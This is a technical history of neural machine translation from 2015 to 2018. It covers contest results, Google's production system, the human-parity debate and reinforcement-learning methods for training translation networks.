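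The Montreal team could not explain why its systems did worse when translating into English. One likely reason is that the phrase-based teams had very large amounts of English text for their language models, and Montreal submitted its systems before back-translation was available. A software fault also affected German–English translation, because the program that split text into words treated two kinds of apostrophe differently.

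The International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) ran a contest on transcripts of TED talks. Luong (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation for Spoken Language Domains*, wrote that few people had yet tried neural translation on speech. He and Christopher Manning of Stanford entered an ensemble of eight networks for English–German, which scored 30.1 on that year's test set. Way (2018), in *Quality expectations of machine translation*, puts the ensemble's lead over several statistical systems at more than five BLEU points, far more than the margins in earlier comparisons. Other teams at the workshop still used neural networks as components. Peter, Toutounchi and colleagues (2015), from RWTH Aachen, used them to rerank the output of their phrase-based systems for German–English.

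### 2016: Edinburgh

Edinburgh entered eight directions at WMT 2016 with networks that combined attention, byte-pair encoding and back-translation. In *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) reported gains of 4.3 to 11.2 BLEU over their own baselines, which already had attention and byte-pair encoding. The smallest gain was for English–Czech on development data, and the largest was for Romanian–English on the test set. The table shows how the scores rose in two directions.

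| System | German–English | Romanian–English |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.5 | 22.7 |
| Dropout added | not used | 27.8 |
| Romanian accents removed | not applicable | 29.2 |
| Back-translation added | 36.2 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble | 37.5 | 33.9 |
| Reranking by a right-to-left network | 38.6 | not used |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which keeps it from memorising a small dataset. This was valuable for Romanian, which had only 600,000 sentence pairs. The last step addressed a flaw in the decoder, which sometimes chose a word because it fitted the preceding output, regardless of the source. A second network, trained to write each sentence from last word to first, rescored the 50 best candidate translations, so that each word also had to fit what came after it.

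These are the official human rankings of Edinburgh's neural systems.

| Direction | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 1 of 15 | won outright |
| German–English | 1 of 10 | won outright |
| English–Czech | 1 of 20 | won outright |
| Czech–English | 1 of 12 | won outright |
| English–Romanian | 1–2 of 12 | tied with a combination of systems that included Edinburgh's models |
| Romanian–English | 1–2 of 7 | tied with an online service |
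| Russian–English | 4–5 of 10 | in a five-way tie for first |
| English–Russian | 2–5 of 12 | behind a rule-based system |

Edinburgh's phrase-based system competed in some of the same contests. On English–German it came 13th or 14th of 15, while neural systems took first, second and fourth place. The company MetaMind came second, and a joint entry from New York University and Montreal came fourth. Chung, Cho and Bengio (2016) described this joint entry, among others, in *NYU-MILA Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT’16*.

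Other teams entered neural systems for English–Finnish, and the best one tied for first with two online services and two other entries. Nobody entered a neural system for Finnish–English or for Turkish–English in either direction, so older methods won those. PROMT's rule-based system won English–Russian, although its BLEU score was low. The organisers warned that BLEU could not fairly compare different kinds of system, and gave rule-based systems as the clearest example.

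Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2017), in *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation*, concluded that neural systems had significantly outperformed phrase-based ones in eight of the nine translation directions with neural entries. The exception was Russian–English, where the best phrase-based entry ranked higher, though not significantly. The count of eight is a little generous, because in three of those directions the best neural entry officially tied with at least one online service that the organisers described as statistical. The rankings still left little doubt that neural systems were better for European news text with plenty of training data.

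### What kinds of errors disappeared

A ranking does not show why judges preferred one translation to another. In *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (2016), Luisa Bentivogli and three co-authors examined output from the Stanford system and three statistical systems in the IWSLT contest. Professional translators corrected 600 English–German outputs, and the researchers counted the changes. This avoids one problem with BLEU, because translators can leave acceptable wording unchanged even if it differs from the reference translation.

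According to Way, the neural output needed about a quarter fewer edits than that of the best phrase-based system. It had 19% fewer errors in word forms, 17% fewer in word choice and 50% fewer in word order. It also had 70% fewer misplaced verbs. Phrase-based systems were known to misplace German verbs, so English–German was a favourable test for the neural system. The neural system's lead also shrank as sentences got longer.

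Klubička and colleagues trained three English–Croatian systems on the same 4.8 million sentence pairs: a phrase-based one, a "factored" phrase-based one that also modelled Croatian grammar, and a neural one. Two annotators with degrees in English linguistics then marked and classified by hand every error in the three systems' translations of 100 news sentences. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.51 on the same scale as WMT's.

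| Words marked as errors, both annotators | Phrase-based | Factored | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 1,010 | 809 | 469 |
| Agreement (number, gender, case) | 370 | 276 | 102 |
| Word order | 84 | 64 | 22 |
| Unintelligible | 46 | 47 | 0 |
| Omission | 35 | 23 | 49 |

The published 54% reduction in errors, from 1,010 to 469, is based on the number of words inside marked errors, so one long error can count as much as several short ones. Counting each error once gives a reduction of 44% for one annotator and 50% for the other. By either method, the neural system, which was given no grammatical information, made far fewer agreement errors than the system built to handle Croatian grammar.

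The neural system made more omissions, however. Its translations were slightly shorter, at 18.4 words per sentence against 19.0, and Klubička and colleagues suspected that it sacrificed completeness for fluency. Readers can easily miss such errors because a neural translation can read perfectly even when it leaves something out, whereas a phrase-based system's mistakes usually make the sentence awkward.

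Other evaluations were less favourable. In *Is Neural Machine Translation the New State of the Art?* (2017), Sheila Castilho and colleagues described three studies, covering online shop listings, patents and university courses. The neural output was more fluent, but not consistently more accurate or easier to correct. They warned the field against overselling the method. Their results do not contradict the WMT rankings, which came from news text, but they show that winning at WMT did not guarantee less work for translators of other kinds of text.

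Way nevertheless thought BLEU understated the improvement. He described typical gains at WMT 2016 as about two points, too small for an industrial user to notice, and argued that such large reductions in word-order and grammar errors should have raised scores much more. Montreal's English–Czech result suggests the opposite, so BLEU does not seem to have consistently favoured one method.

### How the field responded

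Some of the leading neural systems came from people who had been building rival phrase-based and syntax-based systems. Machine Translate, a website about the field, lists Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch as co-authors of Edinburgh's phrase-based entry for 2015. Rico Sennrich and Haddow also published a syntax-based system that year and used it as a baseline in the papers on byte-pair encoding and back-translation. Within a year of those 2015 entries, all three had won with neural networks.

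Others combined the two methods. Edinburgh and Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań put neural networks inside a phrase-based system, which ranked first for Russian–English in 2016. *Vocabulary Manipulation for Neural Machine Translation* (Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah, 2016), from IBM, used a phrase table to pick the few target words that a network needed to score for each sentence. This method scored one BLEU point higher than Montreal's large-vocabulary system.

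David Chiang, known for a hierarchical version of phrase-based translation, turned to neural translation. In *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation*, Nguyen and Chiang (2017) studied the tendency of neural systems to replace a rare word with one that fits the context but means something else. They added a more direct connection from the source words to the output, which helped the network memorise translations of rare words. This raised scores by up to 4.3 BLEU.

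Way was more cautious. In 2018 he still doubted that neural translation could replace statistical translation entirely, because it took longer to train, translated more slowly and did worse with little data. Google had already accepted the longer training and slower translation when it began replacing its phrase-based service in 2016.

Much of the expertise in statistical translation concerned reordering models, feature weights, phrase tables and very large language models, and it quickly lost value. Even adding an n-gram language model to a network helped little. When the Montreal team used one to rerank the network's candidate translations in 2015, BLEU rose by at most half a point and another automatic measure got worse. Knowledge of the data still helped, as the improvement from removing Romanian accents shows. Researchers also still used alignment programs to build dictionaries and the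 Moses scripts to split text into words.

The contests made it easier for researchers to switch to neural methods. Everyone used the same training data and test sets, and translation researchers judged the output themselves, so they trusted the results a machine-learning laboratory got by entering. Open code then let them adopt the new method without building a system from scratch. Edinburgh ran its 2015 experiments on Montreal's software and built its 2016 systems on a publicly available tutorial program. It released the improved version as Nematus, together with its synthetic data and trained models. Universities could also supply the computing power needed. One graphics card could back-translate about 200,000 sentences a day, and the English–Czech baseline took three weeks to train. By 2019 there were many alternatives to Nematus, and Stahlberg lists 19 neural translation toolkits updated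 within the previous year.

Stahlberg describes a "radical and sudden departure" from earlier lines of research and points to the rapid growth in papers that mention neural machine translation. A paper can mention the method without using it, so WMT entries are a better measure of the change. Five of 68 entries were purely neural in 2015, and at least 14 of 102, from four teams, were in 2016. Philipp Koehn wrote that almost all entries were neural in 2017. So most teams were still using older methods when Edinburgh won, and switched within about a year of seeing the results.

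## Google replaces its phrase-based service, 2016

Edinburgh's winning networks at WMT 2016 had to translate only a few thousand news sentences before a deadline, but Google Translate had more than 500 million monthly users, who translated about 140 billion words a day and expected immediate results. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a New York Times Magazine article, reports that Google's neural prototype was far from ready for this in February 2016, when it took ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence.

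Neural systems were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes skipped part of the source sentence. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) set out to fix all three weaknesses. The rare-word errors and omissions were familiar from the contests, but they matter more to a user who can't read the original.

### Eight layers in each network

Google's new system was an LSTM encoder–decoder with attention, like those of 2015. Its encoder and decoder had eight layers each, twice as many as in Google's 2014 system. Wu and colleagues found that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight.

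They suspected vanishing and exploding gradients, this time between layers instead of between words. The remedy was a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output:

xᵢ = LSTMᵢ(xᵢ₋₁) + xᵢ₋₁.

Here xᵢ₋₁ is the vector from the layer below. Part of the error now passes down through the addition, multiplied by 1, whatever happens inside the LSTM. The LSTM's memory cell uses the same kind of addition from one word to the next.

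Other parts of the design came from the need to run the layers on separate GPUs at the same time. A layer that reads from left to right can start on the first word as soon as the layer below has processed it, but one that reads from right to left must wait for the last word. Wu and colleagues therefore let only the bottom encoder layer read in both directions. They also computed the attention weights from the bottom decoder layer, because using the top one would have meant running each word through all eight layers before starting the next.

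To handle rare words, Google's system used wordpieces, subword units similar to those of byte-pair encoding. Google had developed them for Japanese and Korean speech recognition. With 32,000 wordpieces, a single network scored 38.95 BLEU on the WMT'14 English–French test set, against 37.90 with whole words and 37.0 for Edinburgh's phrase-based system. A network that worked letter by letter scored 38.01 but took five times as long to translate.

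Training on the 36 million WMT sentence pairs took about six days on 96 GPUs, with eight GPUs for each of twelve copies of the network. Google's own collections were 100 to 1,000 times larger. Schuster (2017) wrote in the slides for a talk, *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, that a typical run covered 300 million sentence pairs in a week, only 15% of the data available for English–French. That implies a total of about two billion pairs.

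### Penalties for short and incomplete translations

Beam search looks for the translation with the highest log probability. Every extra word makes that number more negative, so the search favours short outputs, and leaving something out is an easy way to be short. Wu and colleagues changed the score to

score(Y, X) = log P(Y | X) / lp(Y) + cp(X, Y),

where X is the source sentence and Y a candidate translation. The first correction, length normalisation, divides by

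lp(Y) = (5 + |Y|)^α / 6^α,

where |Y| is the number of output symbols. Because the log probability is negative and lp grows with length, the division helps longer candidates more. The second correction is the coverage penalty,

cp(X, Y) = β × Σᵢ log( min( Σⱼ pᵢⱼ, 1 ) ).

Here pᵢⱼ is the attention weight on source word i when the decoder produces output symbol j. The inner sum is the total attention on source word i. The penalty for a word is zero if its total is 1 or more, and becomes large as the total approaches 0.

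Suppose the source is "she is tired today", and one candidate translation leaves out "today". The log probabilities below are invented, α and β are both 0.2, and the lengths include the end-of-sentence symbol. In the short candidate, "today" receives a total attention of 0.2, and every other source word receives at least 1.

| | elle est fatiguée | elle est fatiguée aujourd'hui |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | −1.50 | −1.70 |
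| After length normalisation | −1.38 | −1.53 |
| After the coverage penalty | −1.71 | −1.53 |

The incomplete translation scores higher until the coverage penalty lowers its score by 0.32. On English–French development data, setting both α, which controls length normalisation, and β, which controls the coverage penalty, to 0.2 raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4, while setting both to 1 lowered it to 27.2. The coverage penalty alone also raised BLEU to 31.4, and length normalisation alone raised it to 31.2, so the two corrections mostly fix the same problem.

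Attention indicates only roughly what the decoder has translated, and more than a year after the launch Schuster still listed dropped words first among the system's problems.

### Eight-bit arithmetic

Google's engineers tested how slow the service could be by adding artificial delays for a small share of users. According to Lewis-Kraus, users did not react when a translation took twice or even five times as long as usual, but they did at eight times. For heavily used languages such as French and Chinese, the team could accept almost no slowdown.

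Part of the answer was a new chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which does less precise arithmetic much faster. Google designed it after Jeff Dean, who led the research group Google Brain, calculated that the company would otherwise need two or three times as many computers if everyone spoke to their Android phone for three minutes a day.

To use it, Wu and colleagues stored the network's weights as 8-bit integers. For each row of a weight matrix, the program divides every weight by the largest absolute value in the row, multiplies by 127 and rounds. If the largest weight is 0.5, a weight of 0.2 becomes 50.8, which rounds to 51 and stands for 0.2008. Such errors are tiny, but in a deep LSTM they can build up over many words and layers, so the researchers kept the memory cells and the sums between layers at 16 bits. During training they also gradually narrowed the range allowed for these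 values from ±8 to ±1, so that the integers would cover only a small range.

Translating a development set of 6,003 sentences took 384 seconds on a machine with one TPU, 1,322 seconds on the machine's ordinary processors (CPUs) and 3,028 seconds with a GPU. The GPU was slowest partly because beam search moved data between it and the CPUs at every step, and Wu and colleagues wrote that their program did not use it fully. Only the TPU run used 8-bit arithmetic, so its 3.4-fold speedup over the CPUs reflects both the new chip and the lower precision. The BLEU score was 31.21 on the TPU and 31.20 on the other two, so the lower precision did not measurably harm translation quality. For the service as a whole, Schuster reported that the time per sentence fell from 10 seconds to 0.2 seconds in two months.

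### What "60% fewer errors" measured

Wu and colleagues announced that the system reduced translation errors by an average of 60% compared with Google's phrase-based service. Nobody had counted errors. Raters fluent in both languages gave each translation a score from 0 ("completely nonsense translation") to 6 (perfect), and the percentage is the share of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators that the neural system closed. For English–Spanish, this is

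(5.428 − 4.885) / (5.504 − 4.885) = 0.543 / 0.619,

which the researchers gave as 87%. The table lists all six directions, each with 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news websites. The last column, calculated from the same ratings, uses a perfect score of 6 as the target instead of the human translators' score.

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to 6 closed |
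|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English–French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English–Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish–English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French–English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese–English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

The neural system improved on the phrase-based one in every translation direction. The percentages are much less reliable because they depend on how good the human translators were. Had the French–English translators scored 5.7 instead of 5.404, the same neural output would have closed 45% of the gap, not 83%. Chinese–English had the largest gain in points, yet its percentage is one of the lowest. The ratings aren't error counts, so they can't establish the headline figure. It may not be far wrong, though, because the English–Croatian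 study did count errors and found about half as many in the neural output.

The ratings were noisy. Wu and colleagues illustrated this with the source sentence "She was spotted three days later by a dog walker trapped in the quarry". A rater gave the phrase-based translation a 6, although it had a grammatical mistake and changed the meaning. In another source sentence, recent events had "unnerved" foreign investors. The neural translation reads well in French, but in it the events had attracted investors, which is nearly the opposite of the original. It scored 2, and the phrase-based version scored 5.

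Raters who see sentences in isolation also miss some mistakes. The French translation of "It was closed" must use "il" if the previous sentence is about a museum and "elle" if it is about a school, but a rater who sees only "It was closed" will accept either. Raters can't notice when a system translates the same name in two different ways in one article, either. Wu and colleagues called their test sentences "relatively simplistic" and left longer inputs for later work. Le and Schuster (2016) also acknowledged in the announcement, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, that the system ignored the rest of the page and could make errors "that a human translator would never make".

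Google's users also often typed odd fragments rather than the kind of sentences found in news articles and encyclopedias, and the network could translate unusual input into unrelated text. Schuster's examples included "xxx", which it translated into Chinese as "Oxford dictionary", and "5 days ago", which it translated into Korean as "6 days ago".

Some press coverage greatly overstated the results. At the party for the paper's release, Schuster complained to Lewis-Kraus about a headline that called Google's translations indistinguishable from human ones. He had wanted to convey that they were much better than before but not as good as people's.

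### The switch at Google

Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered neural translation to the public before Google did. It launched a Chinese–English system on 20 May 2015, as Zhongjun He reported in *Baidu Translate* (2015). Baidu combined the neural system with its statistical one and kept using stored examples for idioms and rules for dates and numbers. Hua Wu, who led Baidu's language technology, later explained that features from the statistical system had helped with unknown and skipped words. According to the China News Service report of this account, *吴华博士讲解百度机器翻译技术*, the gain over the older method was more than seven points on Baidu's own tests. A neural system could therefore serve the public within eight months of the first papers, as long as an older system compensated for its weaknesses.

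Google's project began in September 2015, when Mike Schuster, Yonghui Wu and Zhifeng Chen started rebuilding the 2014 translation network on the company's new software, TensorFlow. According to Lewis-Kraus, they needed two months just to reproduce the old results. Quoc Le, who had co-written the original code, couldn't always explain it.

At a company retreat in February 2016, Dean and his colleague Greg Corrado suggested to Macduff Hughes, the director of Google Translate, that the service replace its phrase-based system with a neural one. Hughes thought this might take three years, although Baidu's neural system had by then been running for nine months. Dean thought they could do it by the end of the year.

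A month later, they compared the two systems on English–French, a pair that Hughes had advised against because the old system was already good at it. The neural system scored seven BLEU points higher. Human raters scored its translations 0.4 points higher on the six-point scale, roughly as much as the old system had improved in its lifetime. In mid-March, Hughes stopped all work on the old system.

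The team grew from three people to more than thirty by April, and it received 2,000 extra GPUs within ten days of asking. But one model began dropping every number in a sentence, and no one could see why. The TPUs also did not work at first, and Yonghui Wu spent two months with a hardware engineer finding the cause.

Lewis-Kraus watched much of this himself, and the dates in his detailed account of the project mostly match Google's. He is less reliable on the earlier research. He writes that Le's 2014 network did not work very well on sentences of more than about seven words, but the published results contradict this.

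Google quietly switched a tenth of its Chinese–English users to the neural system in early September 2016. On 27 September, Le and Schuster announced that it now handled all Chinese–English translation on the website and mobile apps, about 18 million translations a day. In November, Google announced neural translation to and from English for French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. Google's *Found in translation* reported that these languages accounted for more than 35% of all queries. Eadicicco (2016), in *Why Google's Translation App Is About to Get Much Better*, dates the announcement to 15 November. By August 2017, according to Schuster's timeline, the neural system covered 97 languages.

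### What it cost a smaller company

A company could build a usable neural system without hardware on Google's scale. In October 2016 SYSTRAN, a long-established maker of rule-based translation software, put neural demonstration systems for 32 language pairs online. It had started from free code written at Harvard. Crego, Kim and colleagues (2016) estimated in *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* that Google's 96 GPUs had cost about $250,000. SYSTRAN trained most of its networks on a single $2,500 card, and a full run took just under a month.

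Crego and colleagues also tested adapting a general system to a specialised subject, which mattered more to their customers than to Google's. They trained an existing English–French network on 4,393 more lines from the European Medicines Agency. Each pass took less than 50 seconds. After one pass, the network scored within one BLEU point of a network trained from scratch on all the data for more than 17 hours.

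In SYSTRAN's own ranking tests, its English-to-French system beat the existing online services. But its French-to-English system ranked below Google Translate, which had not yet switched that pair to neural translation, and further below Microsoft's service. As in Montreal's 2015 results, phrase-based systems were harder to beat when the output was English. SYSTRAN's most noticeable errors were missing words, although reviewers judged about half of the omissions acceptable.

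Microsoft also launched a neural service in the autumn of 2016, so four companies had neural translators online within about eighteen months of Baidu's launch. SYSTRAN's researchers called the claim that output was "almost indistinguishable" from human translation strong but very vague. They wrote that it would depend on the task, the humans and the kind of evaluation.

### The human-parity dispute

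In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft tried to define human parity precisely. A system reached parity if there was no statistically significant difference between people's scores for its translations and for human translations of the same test set. Bilingual crowd workers compared each translated sentence with the Chinese original and rated its accuracy from 0 to 100.

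| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| New human translation | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 |
| Official WMT human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public service, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google's public service, October 2017 | 54.1 |

By this definition, the research system, which combined the output of nine networks, had reached parity, but the public services had not. A year after Google's launch, its Chinese–English translations still scored 14 points below the new human translations.

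Parity also depended on which human translation the system was compared with. The research system would have looked clearly superhuman against the official WMT translation, which contained errors. Hassan and colleagues saw this problem and paid for a better translation. They also warned that their result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text. But their raters, like Google's, judged one sentence at a time.

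Two groups re-examined the result that year. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed the translations to professional translators, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles. The translators had no significant preference between machine and human translations when judging the accuracy of single sentences, but they preferred the human translations when they read whole articles.

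Antonio Toral, Sheila Castilho, Ke Hu and Andy Way found a different flaw. Much of the Chinese in the test set was a translation from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. The human translations were better than the machine translations on the articles originally written in Chinese. Professional translators also distinguished human from machine output more reliably than non-experts did.

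These objections are convincing because, in each case, changing one condition of the test made the parity disappear. Microsoft's narrower finding, that crowd workers could not tell the two sets of translations apart one sentence at a time, still stands. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) advises evaluators to use professional translators, whole documents and texts originally written in the source language. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-tested claims from WMT 2019 in three translation directions, using professional raters and more context, and upheld only the claim of parity for English–German.

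## Training translators by reward

All the neural systems described so far, from the 2014 encoder–decoders to the service Google launched, learned by maximum likelihood to predict one correct word at a time. But researchers compared the systems by BLEU, and Google's raters scored whole sentences. From late 2015, several groups used reinforcement learning to train translation networks on the evaluation score itself. BLEU usually rose by a point or two, though researchers have argued ever since about how much of the gain came from the reward.

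### What supervised training leaves out

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave two reasons for the change. The first was a problem they called exposure bias. During training, the network always predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference translation, but in use it predicts from its own earlier words, some of which are wrong. A network trained to continue "he does not" with "go" may be unable to continue "he goes" correctly, because its training never paired that beginning with this German sentence.

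Suppose a network gets 2% of words wrong when all the previous words are right. Its chance of finishing a 25-word sentence without a mistake is then 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, it has to continue from a kind of prefix it wasn't trained on. Its error rate is probably higher there, so one mistake tends to lead to more.

The second reason is that the loss treats every wrong translation alike. If the reference is "he does not go home", maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of exactly those words, without favouring "he is not going home" over "he goes yes home". BLEU does distinguish between wrong outputs, but ordinary training cannot use it because a tiny change to one weight normally leaves every output word the same, so the score does not change and the gradient is zero. Minimum error rate training needs no gradient, but its search works only for the few feature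 weights of a phrase-based system, not the millions in a network.

### From a score to a gradient

The way out is to let the network choose its words at random according to its own probabilities, and to maximise the average reward. Let p(y) be the probability of translation y and r(y) its reward. The average, or expected, reward is

J = Σ p(y) × r(y),

where the sum runs over every possible translation. Unlike the score of a single output, J changes smoothly with the weights, because the probabilities do. For any weight θ,

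dJ/dθ = Σ r(y) × dp(y)/dθ.

No computer could list all these translations. But since the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, the same sum equals

dJ/dθ = Σ p(y) × r(y) × d log p(y)/dθ.

The expected reward is an average over possible translations, each weighted by how often the network produces it, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The program samples a translation, obtains its reward, and adjusts the network's weights to make that translation more probable, in proportion to the reward. Ronald Williams published this rule, REINFORCE, in 1992. The rule doesn't require the derivative of the reward function, so the reward can be a BLEU score or a person's opinion.

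Estimates from single samples are very noisy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, REINFORCE makes every sampled translation more probable, even a bad one, and the good ones win only because they rise faster. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, usually an estimate of the average reward, so that translations scoring below average become less probable. The baseline does not change the gradient on average, because

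Σ p(y) × b × d log p(y)/dθ = b × d(Σ p(y))/dθ = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1.

A network that has translated part of "er geht ja nicht nach hause" as "he does not" might give the next word "go" a probability of 0.3, "goes" 0.5 and "walk" 0.2. If the finished sentences would earn rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the average reward, weighted by probability, is 0.57. This average is the baseline, b. The softmax function computes the probabilities from a score for each word, and training adjusts those scores. When the network samples a word whose sentence earns reward r, a gradient update with a step size of 1 changes that word's score by (r − b) × (1 − p) and every other word's score by −(r − b) × p, where p is the probability of the word whose score is changing.

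| Sampled word | Reward minus baseline | New p(go) | New p(goes) | New p(walk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | +0.33 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| goes | −0.17 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| walk | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| none (supervised update towards "go") | | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

If the network samples "walk", the update makes "goes" slightly more probable, although "goes" is the worst of the three. Such errors cancel out over many samples. On average, the score of "go" rises by 0.099, while the score of "goes" falls by 0.085 and that of "walk" by 0.014. Without the baseline, sampling "goes" would have raised its probability from 0.50 to 0.58.

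The last row uses the same formula with the correct word in place of the sampled one and a reward of 1. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out this similarity, noting that in REINFORCE the sampled word acts as a substitute for the correct one. A supervised update is much more efficient because it always uses the correct word.

### MIXER

An untrained network has almost no chance of sampling a translation that earns a useful reward. The English vocabulary in Ranzato and colleagues' experiment had 22,822 words, which can form about 10¹⁰⁹ sequences of 25 words, nearly all of them worthless as translations. The researchers never got REINFORCE to converge from a random start.

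Their solution, MIXER, starts with supervised training and introduces the reward gradually, from the end of the sentence backwards. The translation network first trained by maximum likelihood for 25 passes through the data. For the next five passes, it used the same method on all but the last three words of each sentence. It generated those three words itself and learned from them by REINFORCE, with the BLEU score of the result as the reward. It then generated the last six words for another five passes, then the last nine, and so on until it was producing whole sentences. At each word, a small linear model estimated the baseline from the network's hidden state.

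The translation network was an LSTM with attention and 256 hidden units, very small for the time. Ranzato and colleagues trained it on about 153,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talk subtitles. They compared MIXER with two methods that also fed the network its own output during training but used no reward.

One of these, Data as Demonstrator, sometimes replaces the previous reference word with the network's own prediction. The target is still the reference word at that position, even when that word makes no sense there. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again. The other method, end-to-end backpropagation, feeds the network a weighted mixture of its most probable words, so that gradients can pass through the choice of word.

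| Training method | Translation (BLEU) | Headline writing (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 17.74 | 13.01 |
| End-to-end backpropagation | 17.77 | 12.78 |
| Data as Demonstrator | 20.12 | 12.18 |
| MIXER | 20.73 | 16.22 |

In translation, MIXER gained 3.0 points, but Data as Demonstrator gained 2.4 without any reward, despite its odd targets, so supervised learning could provide most of the improvement. The headline task was to summarise the first sentence of a news article. It was scored with ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, which counts how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output. On this task Data as Demonstrator did worse than ordinary training, and only MIXER helped.

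In the main experiment, MIXER scored 5.80 BLEU when its reward was ROUGE, compared with 9.32 when its reward was BLEU and 8.16 for plain maximum-likelihood training. Training for ROUGE had made the output worse by BLEU, even though both measures count overlapping words.

### Many samples, or a second network

A month after MIXER, researchers at Tsinghua University and Baidu published a method that reduces the noise by comparing many translations of the same sentence. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted it from statistical translation. The network samples up to 100 candidates for each source sentence, and the program adds the reference translation to the set. Training then lowers the risk,

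Σ Q(y) × Δ(y), where Q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α.

Δ is the negative of the sentence's BLEU score, and both sums cover only the candidates in the set. In the paper's example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the risk is −0.50. Raising the best candidate's probability to 0.7 and lowering the other two to 0.1 and 0.2 reduces the risk to −0.83.

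The exponent α matters because the probabilities of whole sentences differ enormously. Without the exponent, a candidate e²⁰ (about 500 million) times as probable as another would take almost all the weight. With α at 0.005, the setting Shen and colleagues chose, it gets only 1.1 times the other's weight, so the network learns from all the candidates.

Applied to a network already trained by maximum likelihood, this method raised English–French from 29.88 to 31.30 BLEU and English–German from 16.45 to 18.02. On Chinese–English, the gain reached 7.2 points. Shen and colleagues suspected that this gain was larger because the Chinese test sets had four reference translations per sentence and because distant languages benefit more. Two people also compared 100 Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred the new version in 54% of cases and the old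 one in 22%, while the other preferred the new version in 53% and the old one in 25%. The test was very small, but the improvement was visible to both readers.

A single reward for a whole sentence still does not show which words raised or lowered it. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a second network, the critic, to predict the translation's final score for each possible next word. The translation network, called the actor, then learns to give more probability to words with higher predicted scores. In the example above, a perfect critic would predict 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. One update would then change the actor's scores by +0.099, −0.085 and −0.014, the exact average that REINFORCE reaches only over many samples.

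Because the system needs the critic only during training, the critic could use the reference translation as input, an advantage that agents in reinforcement learning normally lack. Bahdanau and colleagues trained the actor by maximum likelihood first, then the critic on the actor's output, then both together. They rewarded each word by how much it changed the score of the partial translation, so the critic received feedback before the end of the sentence. The critic tended to give values that were far too high to words the actor almost never used, and training worked only with a penalty that pulled the critic's predictions towards their average.

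The results depended on how the finished network chose its words. The table gives the gains over maximum-likelihood training with beam search and with greedy decoding, which simply takes the most probable word at each step. The beam search figures for MIXER are approximate because Bahdanau and colleagues read them off a graph.

| Experiment | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| MIXER, German–English | +3.0 | about +1.6 |
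| Actor–critic, German–English, small network | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| Actor–critic with maximum likelihood, German–English, better encoder | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| Actor–critic with maximum likelihood, English–French | +1.5 | +0.4 |

Beam search and reward training evidently correct some of the same errors. A greedy decoder cannot undo a bad word choice, and reward training teaches the network to avoid words that lead to errors later. Beam search catches some of those words by looking ahead. The right-hand column is the relevant one for practical systems, since they used beam search. Its smallest entry comes from the largest dataset.

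In Bahdanau and colleagues' German–English experiments, plain REINFORCE, which has noisier updates, learned the training data more slowly than actor–critic training did, but REINFORCE with the critic's predictions as its baseline got the best test score on the small network. They thought that training on sampled translations helped partly by adding variety to a small dataset, which would mean that some of the gain did not come from the reward.

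### Google's experiment

Google tried reward training on a much stronger network, the eight-layer LSTM system it was preparing for Google Translate. BLEU is unreliable on single sentences, so Wu and colleagues defined a substitute, GLEU, as the reward. GLEU is the number of matching sequences of one to four words, divided by the total number of such sequences in the output or the reference, whichever is larger. For example, the translation "the cat was sitting on the rug" scores zero BLEU against the reference "the cat sat on the mat", but six of its sequences match. It has 22 sequences and the reference has 18, so its GLEU score is 6/22, or 0.27.

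The network first trained by maximum likelihood until it stopped improving. Then, for English–French, came about three days of training on a mixture of the two objectives:

0.017 × log-likelihood + expected reward.

The baseline was the average reward of 15 translations sampled for the same sentence.

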